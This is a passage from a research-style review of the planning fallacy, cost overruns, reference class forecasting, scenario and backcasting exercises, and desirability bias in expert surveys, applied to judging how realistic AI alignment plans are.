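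| | No reminder | Recalled the past | Connected the past to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average error, early or late | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Relating past experience to the current task removed the optimistic bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate, because more people overestimated how long they would take. Removing the bias would still help a funder with a hundred projects, since the forecast errors would largely cancel out, but it would be less useful to someone who has to rely on one plan.

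### People ignore the pessimistic scenarios they write

If people are too optimistic because they imagine only success, writing a pessimistic scenario might help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 78 students described how they would complete an assignment in a best case, a worst case or a realistic case. Independent raters scored the realistic scenarios 7.4 out of 10 for optimism, much closer to the best cases (8.5) than to the worst (2.7). The students then predicted when they would actually finish, and the type of scenario they had written made no significant difference to their predictions. On average they expected to finish more than a day before the deadline, and finished almost exactly on it.

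Perhaps they ignored the worst cases because they found them far-fetched. To test this, researchers in a later experiment had students write scenarios about completing their tax returns, and told some of them to make a pessimistic scenario plausible. This had no effect on the writers' own predictions, but the scenarios did influence other students who read them. Readers expected the writer to finish 22 days before the deadline if the scenario was optimistic, but only six days before it if the scenario was pessimistic. Readers of the pessimistic scenarios expected the writers to finish later than they did, so outsiders don't automatically make better forecasts.

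Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers were motivated to dismiss bad scenarios and may have believed they could overcome any obstacle. Voters have little control over who wins an election, which might explain why imagining a result did change people's expectations in Carroll's experiment. In the premortem experiments, imagining failure lowered people's confidence, but they might not have changed a date. An alignment group could similarly add a chapter on risks to its plan without changing its timetable. Readers can check whether the group changed its dates or probabilities after writing that chapter.

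### Wrong memories

Another explanation is that people consult the past but misremember how long tasks took. If you remember a three-hour job as taking two hours, you will probably allow two hours next time. This account implies that people won't necessarily underestimate a job they have never done. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, note that people often overestimate very short or unfamiliar tasks.

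They also tested whether being personally involved causes the bias. A coin toss decided which student in each pair would do a task and which would watch. Both tended to underestimate how long it took to count 250 sheets of paper and to overestimate how long it took to find the spelling mistakes in a short story. The bias depended more on the task than on who was doing it, which is evidence against a purely motivational explanation. But Roy and colleagues also cite a study in which people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier filing dates than others did, yet filed no earlier. Motivation probably matters for some tasks and not others.

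Wrong memories may explain only part of the error. *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*, by König, Wirz and colleagues, describes a small pretest in which 19 people predicted that building a Lego bird would take them 17 minutes on average. It took them 25, and they afterwards remembered 23. In the main experiment, students who estimated how long one task had taken underestimated the next, unrelated task by less than students who hadn't made that estimate. Keeping written records of their dates and results protects planners against bad memory, but not against the belief that this time is different.

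### Large projects and their extreme cases

People remember planning disasters because they are extreme, so judging how common overruns are requires records of ordinary projects too. The Sydney Opera House is the usual example of such a disaster. In 1957 its planners expected it to cost $7 million and open in 1963, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, has collected many of these records. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that only 8.5% of the projects in a much larger database finished both on budget and on time.

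IT projects show a different pattern, in which a minority of projects accounts for the whole average cost overrun. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. The other projects must therefore have averaged slightly under budget.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,677 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost exactly its estimate. The worst case was a small piece of customised software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) reported in a clarification that 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) cost more than twice their estimate.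 The curve they fitted to these 495 implies that about two in five cost at least four times the estimate and one in twenty cost at least twenty times. The true record is probably worse, because the data exclude abandoned projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their records.

Most of these IT estimates were meant to give the most likely cost. Such estimates can be right for the typical project even though the average cost is much higher, because a project can overrun by 1,000% but can't save more than 100%. An average overrun of 80% therefore shows that a budget based on the most likely cost will be far too small for a few projects, but it doesn't prove that the planners were optimistic. An alignment plan may likewise describe the most likely course of each step accurately and still leave out the rare failure that would ruin the plan.

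### Five explanations for overruns

Honest optimism is only one possible cause of an overrun. The possible causes lead to different predictions, so researchers with the right records could tell them apart.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Planners' private forecasts match their public ones, and are too low even when a low figure brings no advantage |
| Deliberate understatement | Private forecasts are higher than public ones, especially when a low figure wins approval and someone else pays |
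| Choosing the lowest bid | The bids are right on average, but the winning bids are too low |
| Changes of scope | The original design would have cost about what the planners said |
| Chain reactions | Most projects finish near their budgets, while a few with many connected parts overrun enormously |

The students had no contract to win, so some optimistic estimates are clearly honest. But a government department or a construction company has more to gain from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg calls deliberate understatement "strategic misrepresentation" and thinks it is common in large public projects. In the IT data, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times. That fits deliberate understatement, but public projects may also be more complicated or change more often.

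The lowest bid can be too low even if every bidder is honest and unbiased. Suppose five firms bid for a job that would cost any of them £100 million, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of £10 million. The lowest bid will average about £88 million, so the job will overrun by about 13% on average. This is the optimizer's curse applied to contracts, and an investigator could detect it from the losing bids.

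Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that chain reactions caused the extreme IT overruns. When parts of a system depend on each other, a fault in one can force changes in many others. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions could produce the pattern in the data, but it did not establish that they caused the overruns.

The dispute over changes of scope is partly about which estimate to measure overruns from. The choice matters because designs often change a lot between a government's decision to build and the signing of a contract. In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that Flyvbjerg exaggerates overruns by starting from early estimates, and that he has not shown that bias or deception causes the overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that overruns should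 be measured from the estimate the government used when it decided to build. They accepted that scope changes and difficult ground raise costs, but argued that the underlying error is failing to allow for them.

Suppose a government approves a railway at £100 million, signs a contract for £130 million after changing the design, and finally pays £143 million. The overrun is 10% from the contract, which is the fairer test of the builder, but 43% from approval, which is the fairer test of the information the government had when it approved the project. Someone deciding whether to support an alignment plan is in the government's position, so the plan's first published forecast is the one to check later. However, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that you can't tell what caused an overrun from its size. If the government added two stations, part of the extra £43 million paid for something that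 wasn't in the original plan.

### Reference class forecasting

Planning backward is one possible remedy for the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky proposed another, later called reference class forecasting. Their procedure has five steps, shown here for an invented project that its team expects to cost £50 million.

1. Choose a class of similar finished projects. Here there are ten.
2. Find out how they turned out. Divided by their original estimates, their final costs were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5, an average of 1.5.
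3. Ask the team for its own forecast. It thinks its project is better prepared than most and will cost 1.1 times the estimate.
4. Judge how well such forecasts predict results, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose the correlation is 0.4.
5. Start from the class average and move that fraction of the way to the team's forecast: 1.5 + 0.4 × (1.1 − 1.5) = 1.34. The corrected forecast is £67 million.

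PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* outlines the simpler version that Flyvbjerg uses. This version leaves out the team's view of how its project differs from the others and takes the adjustment directly from the class. Half of the ten projects cost no more than 1.25 times their estimates, so a budget of £62.5 million gives the team about an even chance of staying within it. Eight cost no more than 1.6 times their estimates, so a budget of £80 million gives the team about an 80% chance.

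In the 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The UK government later adopted a version of it. The Treasury told departments in 2003 to adjust estimates for optimism, and the Department for Transport published adjustments based on Flyvbjerg's data in 2004. For rail, it recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

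An early use of the method was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners' basic estimate was £255 million, and the method raised it to £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned routes and cost £776 million. Because the route changed, the figures can't be compared exactly, but the adjusted forecast doesn't appear to have been too pessimistic.

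The method can reduce overruns without saving money. If a government raises a project's budget from £100 million to £140 million and then spends £140 million, the overrun falls from 40% to zero, but the project costs the same. Managers may also spend more because they have a larger budget. A fair test of the forecasts would check whether about 80% of projects stay within budgets that were set to have an 80% chance of being enough. A test of the savings would compare final costs with those of similar projects that didn't use the method, and would include the money saved when the government cancelled bad projects because of the higher estimates.

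### Which past projects resemble alignment?

Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one, but only for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some problems, such as predicting when leukaemia would be cured, were essentially unique. They suggested that unusual projects may be easier to compare by percentage overrun than by total cost, since different projects can share the same faults in planning.

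Records of finished projects can help with an alignment budget, but the forecast depends on which kind of project the planner chooses for comparison. About 60% of the IT projects stayed within budget. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games studied went over budget. A planner who compares an AI safety programme to software will therefore expect a much better chance of staying within budget than one who compares it to a nuclear power station.

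Finding a reference class that shows whether a plan will reach its goal is harder still. A plan such as *AI 2040* needs governments to act and the technical work to succeed, so it needs at least two classes. Arms control treaties are relevant to the chance that the plan is carried out, while research programmes and safety engineering are relevant to the chance that it succeeds if it is carried out.

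Six past attempts at nuclear arms control are the Baruch Plan of 1946, the 1963 partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM and INF treaties on missiles, and the 1996 comprehensive test ban. Governments never adopted the Baruch Plan, and the comprehensive test ban has not entered into force. The other four took effect, which gives a success rate of 67%. But the United States later withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, so the rate is 33% if success means keeping all the major powers in the agreement. Six hand-picked cases are far too few for a real forecast, but they show that the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. The stricter definition is the relevant one for an AI treaty that must hold until 2040.

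The technical part has the same problem. Suppose that research programmes trying to solve an open problem by a fixed date succeed 20% of the time, and engineering programmes that make a well-understood technology safer succeed 80% of the time. Both figures are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of work is real. Combining these rates with the two treaty rates gives the plan between a 7% and a 53% chance of success.

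| | Research programmes (20%) | Safety engineering (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties that lasted (33%) | 7% | 27% |
| Treaties that took effect (67%) | 13% | 53% |

Past research projects seem the better comparison for a plan that relies on an undiscovered alignment method, and past engineering projects for a plan that mostly applies working methods. Neither comparison is exact. Engineers usually learn from accidents, which may not be possible if the first serious failure is catastrophic. And if AI systems do much of the research, the record of human researchers may be a poor guide to how long it takes. AI companies' missed safety deadlines are a closer comparison for timetables, but there are few of them and they involved much easier tasks than aligning superintelligence.

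Because forecasts differ so much between reference classes, a planner who wants a particular result can probably find a class that supports it. To make this harder, the planner can choose the classes and define success before looking up the results, then publish the forecast from each class. An outsider can choose the classes instead, preferably someone who doesn't care whether the forecast is high or low.

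## Evaluations of scenario planning and backcasting exercises

Reference class forecasting requires records of similar finished projects, and planners without them often write scenarios instead. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) credits the futurist Herman Kahn with the idea that scenarios can give people "ersatz experience" of situations without a clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. Unlike backcasting, most scenario exercises are exploratory, but researchers have at least recorded people's beliefs before and after some of them.

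Even these tests are rare. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticizes the literature for being full of apparent success stories, which reveal nothing about the method's limits. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgment and found three, all conducted with students.

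### Wider ranges or more confidence

The two earliest of these experiments had opposite results. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students estimated figures such as profit margins and market shares for strategic issues they had chosen, with a range around each estimate. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less sure. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

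Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges anyway on thinking about the question again. His students also knew more about their topics than the undergraduates did about theirs. A third possibility is that the two experiments measured different things. A manager who expects a 10% profit margin might widen the range from 8–12% to 5–15% after imagining a recession, and still feel surer that 10% is the best single guess.

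Neither change is an improvement in itself. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so wider ones are probably better, but only comparing them with actual results can show this. Kuhn and Sniezek's students made forecasts that nobody can fully check until the 2040s. An older experiment by Schnaars and Topol (1987) did compare sales forecasts with results. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that participants in that experiment became more confident in their forecasts after reading scenarios, but the forecasts were no more accurate.

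### Experts advising on real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied people closer to real planning. Three US transport agencies wanted advice on highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years, and invited company owners, logistics managers and government planners to day-long workshops. In the first two workshops, each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to different scenarios. Each group spent the morning discussing its scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone heard about the other scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and after the afternoon session.

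By the end of the day, the experts had changed 55% of their judgments in the first workshop and 69% in the second. Yet in the first workshop they were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments both before and after, and in the second their average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. Some experts had become surer and others less sure. The workshops had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so some of the changes may have come from the discussion rather than the scenarios.

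The morning results are more relevant to success plans, because each expert had by then worked with only one future. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had judged useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 31% for investments the group had judged wasteful. The experts moved towards whatever suited their assigned scenario, even though the questions were about the next 30 years in general. The method accounts for part of this shift, since the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful. Even so, a group that spends months on a future in which governments cooperate could easily come to favour projects that are useful only if they do.

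Working with several futures, by contrast, shifted experts toward more flexible choices. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of choices that committed the agency to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. Keeping more options open is a sensible response to uncertainty even if nobody's probability estimates improved.

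The steady averages don't rule out that scenarios inflate probabilities, because nobody asked the experts how likely each scenario was. They rated their confidence that an agency should build something, which is partly a judgment about what is worthwhile.

### Better decisions without better forecasts

In the third student experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Scenario planning reduced this bias, and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have worked hard on a decision may rate it highly whether or not it is good.

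In a later and more objective test, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024, *Overcoming strategic persistence*) had people play a multi-round business simulation in which their original strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. Imagining different futures helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy.

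In this study, a scenario exercise correctly raised people's belief in a strategy. But the researchers had built the game so that players had to change strategy to succeed. In a game that rewarded persistence, the same exercise might have led players to abandon a good strategy.

### Probabilities that add up to 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported what happened when he put political experts through scenario exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to Econlib's summary (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercises, as they should. After the Canadian exercise, they added up to 158% on average. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

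Support theory predicts that people will judge an outcome more likely when they break it into parts. Tetlock's experts began with a vague idea of Canada breaking up, then imagined Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. As each story became more vivid, he wrote, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus."

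Tetlock called open-minded experts who draw on many ideas "foxes", and experts who explain events by one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes generally forecast better, but the exercise did the most harm to the judgment of foxes who specialized in the country under discussion. Hedgehogs were protected because they scoffed at the stranger scenarios. So a planning group can't assume that having knowledgeable, open-minded members will protect it from this effect.

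An invented example shows how an exercise like this can make someone both less narrow-minded and a worse forecaster. Before the exercise, an expert gives a 70% chance that Canada stays together, 20% that only Quebec leaves and 10% that the whole country breaks up. Afterwards, the expert still gives the first outcome 70%, but raises the second to 50% and the third to 38%, for a total of 158%. A facilitator could then divide each figure by 1.58 so that they add up to 100%, giving 44%, 32% and 24%.

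The table shows Brier scores for these forecasts. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better.

| What happens | Before the exercise | After it | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Only Quebec leaves | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| The whole country breaks up | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.87 |

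The exercise improves the expert's score if there is a surprise and worsens it if there isn't. Whether it helps on average depends on how overconfident the expert was beforehand. If the original probabilities were right, the expected score gets worse, from 0.46 to 0.63, and rescaling the new probabilities only brings it back to 0.56. If the expert was overconfident and the true chance of Canada staying together was 50%, with the other two outcomes still in a ratio of two to one, the exercise improves the forecast, but only if somebody rescales the probabilities.

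Schoemaker had reached a similar view of scenarios in 1993. He thought their psychological benefit came from using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. This can work if the two errors are about the same size. Nothing in the exercise ensures that they are, and someone who starts out well calibrated has no overconfidence to correct.

Tetlock's results cover only two topics, and they depend partly on Canada having stayed together. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the side that wanted to remain won by about one percentage point. If a few more people had voted to leave, experts who had taken that possibility seriously would have looked wise, although their probabilities would still have been incoherent.

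His experts also considered many futures, while a success plan usually describes one. This makes the error harder to notice, because a group that gives a probability only to the future it wants has no total to check. The group could also list the main ways of failing, give each a probability, and see whether these and the probability of success add up to 100%.

### When researchers know the right answer

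Goodwin and colleagues tested scenarios on a task with a known answer, with 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make, with a total limit of 750 units. Some students also read two short stories about each product, one hopeful (good reviews, for example) and one gloomy (a dispute with a supplier). The stories were mild for one group and strongly worded for another.

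The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125, whatever demand had been the week before.

| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error | 16.9 units | 24.3 units | 23.4 units |
| Average chance of making enough of a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
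| Expected total sales | 665 units | 628 units | 643 units |

Students who read scenarios made worse forecasts than students who did not and, as a result, worse production decisions. Forecasting software given the same past figures had an average error of 10.7 units. The students seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest week and ignored the other. When demand for a steady product had just been 10 units above average, the right adjustment was zero, but students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios by about 15.

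The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence, which was about equal in all three groups. Demand typically varied by 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others, but the students' stated confidence implied a variation of only about five or six units for both. Yet students who had read scenarios rated them more than 4 out of 5 for usefulness, so participants' praise is poor evidence that an exercise improved their judgment.

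The demand figures were random, so the stories couldn't have helped anyone, though in a real company news of a dispute with a supplier might be useful. Still, the experiment shows that presenting an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together doesn't guarantee a balanced forecast. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments on a related problem. People forecast product demand or a share index assuming that a best or worst case came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite case, which logically should have made no difference.

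A much larger test was more favourable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of more futures and use decision trees, but warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

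Across 85 questions about world events, people with scenario training made more accurate forecasts than people with no training, and people with probability training made the most accurate. The differences were small. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score (lower is better) in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36 respectively.

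Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the warning about totals addressed the error his earlier experts had made. This may be why scenario training helped here, although the experiment didn't test each part of the course separately. The forecasters also got feedback quickly because the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, while people planning for 2040 will get much less.

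### What happened after backcasting exercises

Evaluations of backcasting mostly cover what the participants and their organisations did next. In the best-known, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011), Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt followed up three Dutch exercises from the 1990s. In one exercise, people from companies, government and research had worked back from a future in which new protein foods replaced much of the meat in people's diets. Quist and his colleagues looked for projects, research programmes and networks that had grown out of each exercise, and concluded that backcasting can lead to substantial activity five to ten years later, but doesn't do so automatically.

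Projects started after an exercise are evidence about whether people carry a plan forward. If a funder starts a research programme because of an exercise, the wanted future may have become more likely. The cause is hard to establish, though, because people who spend days discussing new protein foods probably already cared about them and might have started similar projects anyway.

Follow-up studies like this one provide little evidence about whether the participants' expectations were realistic. Suppose they left the exercise believing there was a 60% chance of replacing most meat by the target date, when the real chance was 5%. If they then set up a research programme, the evaluation would count the exercise as a success. Their excessive optimism might even have helped them raise money for the programme.

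Evaluations of scenario work in government have a similar focus. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies of scenario planning to find out which scenarios influence policy and why others fail. It found that even well-made scenarios can have no effect if they lack support from the right people or a firm place in an organisation. A scenario can meet all these conditions and still be very unlikely.

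*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of new studies, describes a case that comes closer to the question of wishful thinking. In 2005, the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for the growth of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which started from destinations in space and assumed that the centre would remain dominant.

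A private company carried NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020. In their own scenarios, the leaders had held on to a belief they found comfortable, and the exploratory scenarios proved more realistic. The centre eventually adopted some of the rejected ideas and formed partnerships with industry. This is a single case described in hindsight, and one of the researchers behind the account had spent more than three decades at NASA, so we can't tell from it how often planners replace unwelcome futures with ones they prefer.

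### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have asked people for probabilities before and after a backcasting exercise and then compared those probabilities with what happened. We therefore don't know whether backcasting makes a wanted future seem more likely than it is, how long any such effect lasts, or whether it is stronger in people who want the future more. Tetlock's exercises are the nearest evidence, but his experts weren't working towards a future they had chosen.

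Recent reviews haven't filled this gap. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely supports the claim with robust evidence. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) brings together earlier systematic reviews, but its aim is to standardize how people run the exercises. Chermack and colleagues, who include Schoemaker and Phadnis, refer to scenario planning's "proven advantages", citing Schoemaker's 1993 article and a 2023 review of reviews. But they also say the field lacks standard criteria for judging a scenario's quality, and they call for better ways to measure how scenarios affect people's thinking.

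Robinson's view that likelihood is the wrong question is a fair defence of an exercise that produces only a vision and a list of policies, but it doesn't justify calling that vision plausible or asking donors to fund it on the grounds that it could well happen.

Long time horizons make testing slow but not impossible. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored experts' long-range forecasts. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where expertise gave no advantage even in shorter-range forecasts. A plan for 2040 also has steps due much sooner, which can be tested earlier. If a group gave each of ten independent steps a 60% chance of happening within three years and only two happened, the group was either very unlucky or too optimistic. With accurate probabilities, two or fewer successes would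 occur only about once in 80 times.

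## Expert surveys that record both desirability and probability

Some surveys record both how much each expert wants a development and how likely they think it is. The answers offer indirect evidence on whether planners overestimate the likelihood of the futures they want.

### How a Delphi study asks both questions

In a Delphi study, experts usually rate short statements about the future, called projections, and can change their ratings after seeing the group's answers.

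Mangelkramer (2024), in *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, surveyed 21 experts on German food and farming. In the first two rounds, the experts rated the desirability of 15 projections from 1 ("absolutely not desirable") to 5 ("absolutely desirable"). For probability, they chose the period in which they expected each change, from 2022–2032 to 2055–2065, or "never". Mangelkramer then picked three projections whose desirability and probability ratings diverged and, in a third round, asked the experts why and what people could do about it.

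Mangelkramer treats a change that is wanted but improbable as a missed opportunity, and one that is unwanted but probable as a threat. People writing a success plan could use a survey in the same way to find where the most work is needed. But if experts rate a change as more probable because they want it, the gap between the two ratings will look too small, and the planners will underestimate the work needed. It would also help to ask for percentages, because an expert who is 55% sure of a change by 2032 and one who is 95% sure could both choose the same period.

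### Higher probabilities for wanted futures

In *Desirability bias in foresight* (2011), Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht analysed data from six Delphi studies. Participants systematically gave higher probabilities to projections they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want. The difference shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

A smaller gap between experts' estimates doesn't necessarily mean a better forecast. Suppose an enthusiast gives a projection 70% and a sceptic gives it 40%. After seeing each other's answers, they move to 60% and 50%. The gap falls from 30 points to 10, but the average is still 55%. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, warn that the later rounds can also introduce errors, because some experts follow the majority and others cling to their first answer.

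Ecken and colleagues are most concerned about panels whose members share a strong wish. On a divided panel, some experts' hopes will partly cancel out others' fears. Almost all the members of a panel of alignment researchers would want a reliable way to align superintelligence by 2035, so any bias in their estimates would mostly be in the same direction.

One proposed procedure estimates, after a study has finished, how much desirability bias affected its results. Decision-makers would see this estimate alongside the ordinary results. Even a simple correction of this kind could change a conclusion. As an invented example, suppose that among experts rating the same projection, each extra point of desirability goes with a probability estimate eight percentage points higher. The correction estimates the probability the panel would have given if it had felt neutral about the projection, meaning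 a desirability rating of 3 on the five-point scale.

| Projection | Average desirability | Panel's estimate | Estimate corrected to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies adopt a common safety standard by 2032 | 4.5 | 60% | 48% |
| A company deploys a system it cannot monitor by 2032 | 1.5 | 50% | 62% |

The panel initially rates the standard as more likely than the unmonitored system. The correction reverses that order, so a funder might move money from promoting the standard to preparing for accidents.

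The correction treats the whole relationship between desirability and probability as bias. If half of it has a good explanation, the corrected figures should be 54% and 56%, which is almost a tie. The correction also needs experts who disagree about what they want. If they all rate the standard 5 out of 5, their answers can't be used to measure how much their wishes affected their estimates, even though such panels need the correction most. The correction is safest when used to check whether a decision would still make sense at the lower estimate.

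### The most specialised experts

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, asked whether organisers should rely on top specialists or on a broader group. He used two large surveys about future technology, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, in which experts rated their own knowledge. He thought self-rating was a good way to choose experts, but those who rated their knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among those with the top ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. They were especially optimistic about whether innovations would be realised, how innovative these would be and whether their country could lead in exploiting them commercially.

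Tichy attributes insiders' optimism to their involvement in the work and to underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. But specialists may also be more optimistic because they know more. If they expect a technology in 2005, everyone else expects it in 2010, and it arrives in 2006, the specialists were closer. Comparing groups of experts can't show whether the optimism is justified without checking their forecasts against what happened.

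One detail does favour Tichy's explanation. Specialists were most optimistic about the least pioneering innovations and about organisational ones. If their optimism had come from knowing about technical advances that others had missed, it should have been greatest for the most pioneering technologies. Organisational innovations depend on many people changing how they work, which a technical specialist may know little about. The same problem arises when only AI researchers estimate the chances of an alignment plan that needs governments to create a new inspectorate.

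Tichy recommends panels whose members have different employers and different levels and kinds of expertise. For an alignment plan, such a panel could include officials who would have to carry it out and engineers who don't work on alignment. Their probability estimates might well be lower, but that alone wouldn't make them more accurate.

### Why experts might want what they expect

An unbiased panel could produce the pattern in the six Delphi studies. People put money and effort into developments they want and try to prevent the ones they fear, so wanted developments should come true more often. Suppose 60% of the wanted projections in a study come true and 30% of the unwanted ones do. Perfectly calibrated experts would give the wanted projections probabilities 30 points higher on average, and adjusting their forecasts to remove this difference would make them less accurate.

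Comparing different experts' ratings of the same projection avoids that problem, but experts, like voters, may want an outcome because they expect it. A researcher might join a project because its method looks promising and only later come to care about it. People may also stop wanting things they think they can't have, which would produce the same correlation between desirability and probability ratings.

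The randomised experiments make it likely that desire has some effect on expert panels too, but we can't tell from them how much of the correlation comes from that effect.

### Do AI forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy them. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions that people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that each forecaster expected this to happen when they were about 70, but nobody kept her data.

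Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law on predictions of human-level AI and found no support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An even spread over the 30 years before and after that point would have put about 17% in the same range.

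AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second null result, from a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, and the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so a forecaster's age was almost unrelated to the predicted wait.

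These results are evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but an odd kind, because a 30-year-old who longs for AI would presumably want it in five years, not fifty. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, so the law could still hold for mind uploading.

In a looser version of the law, described in the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, people predict that AI will arrive before they die. This version is harder to test because 34 of the 95 predictions in the database put AI 16 to 25 years away, and anyone under about 55 who gives that answer will probably expect to live to see AI, whether or not they hope to.

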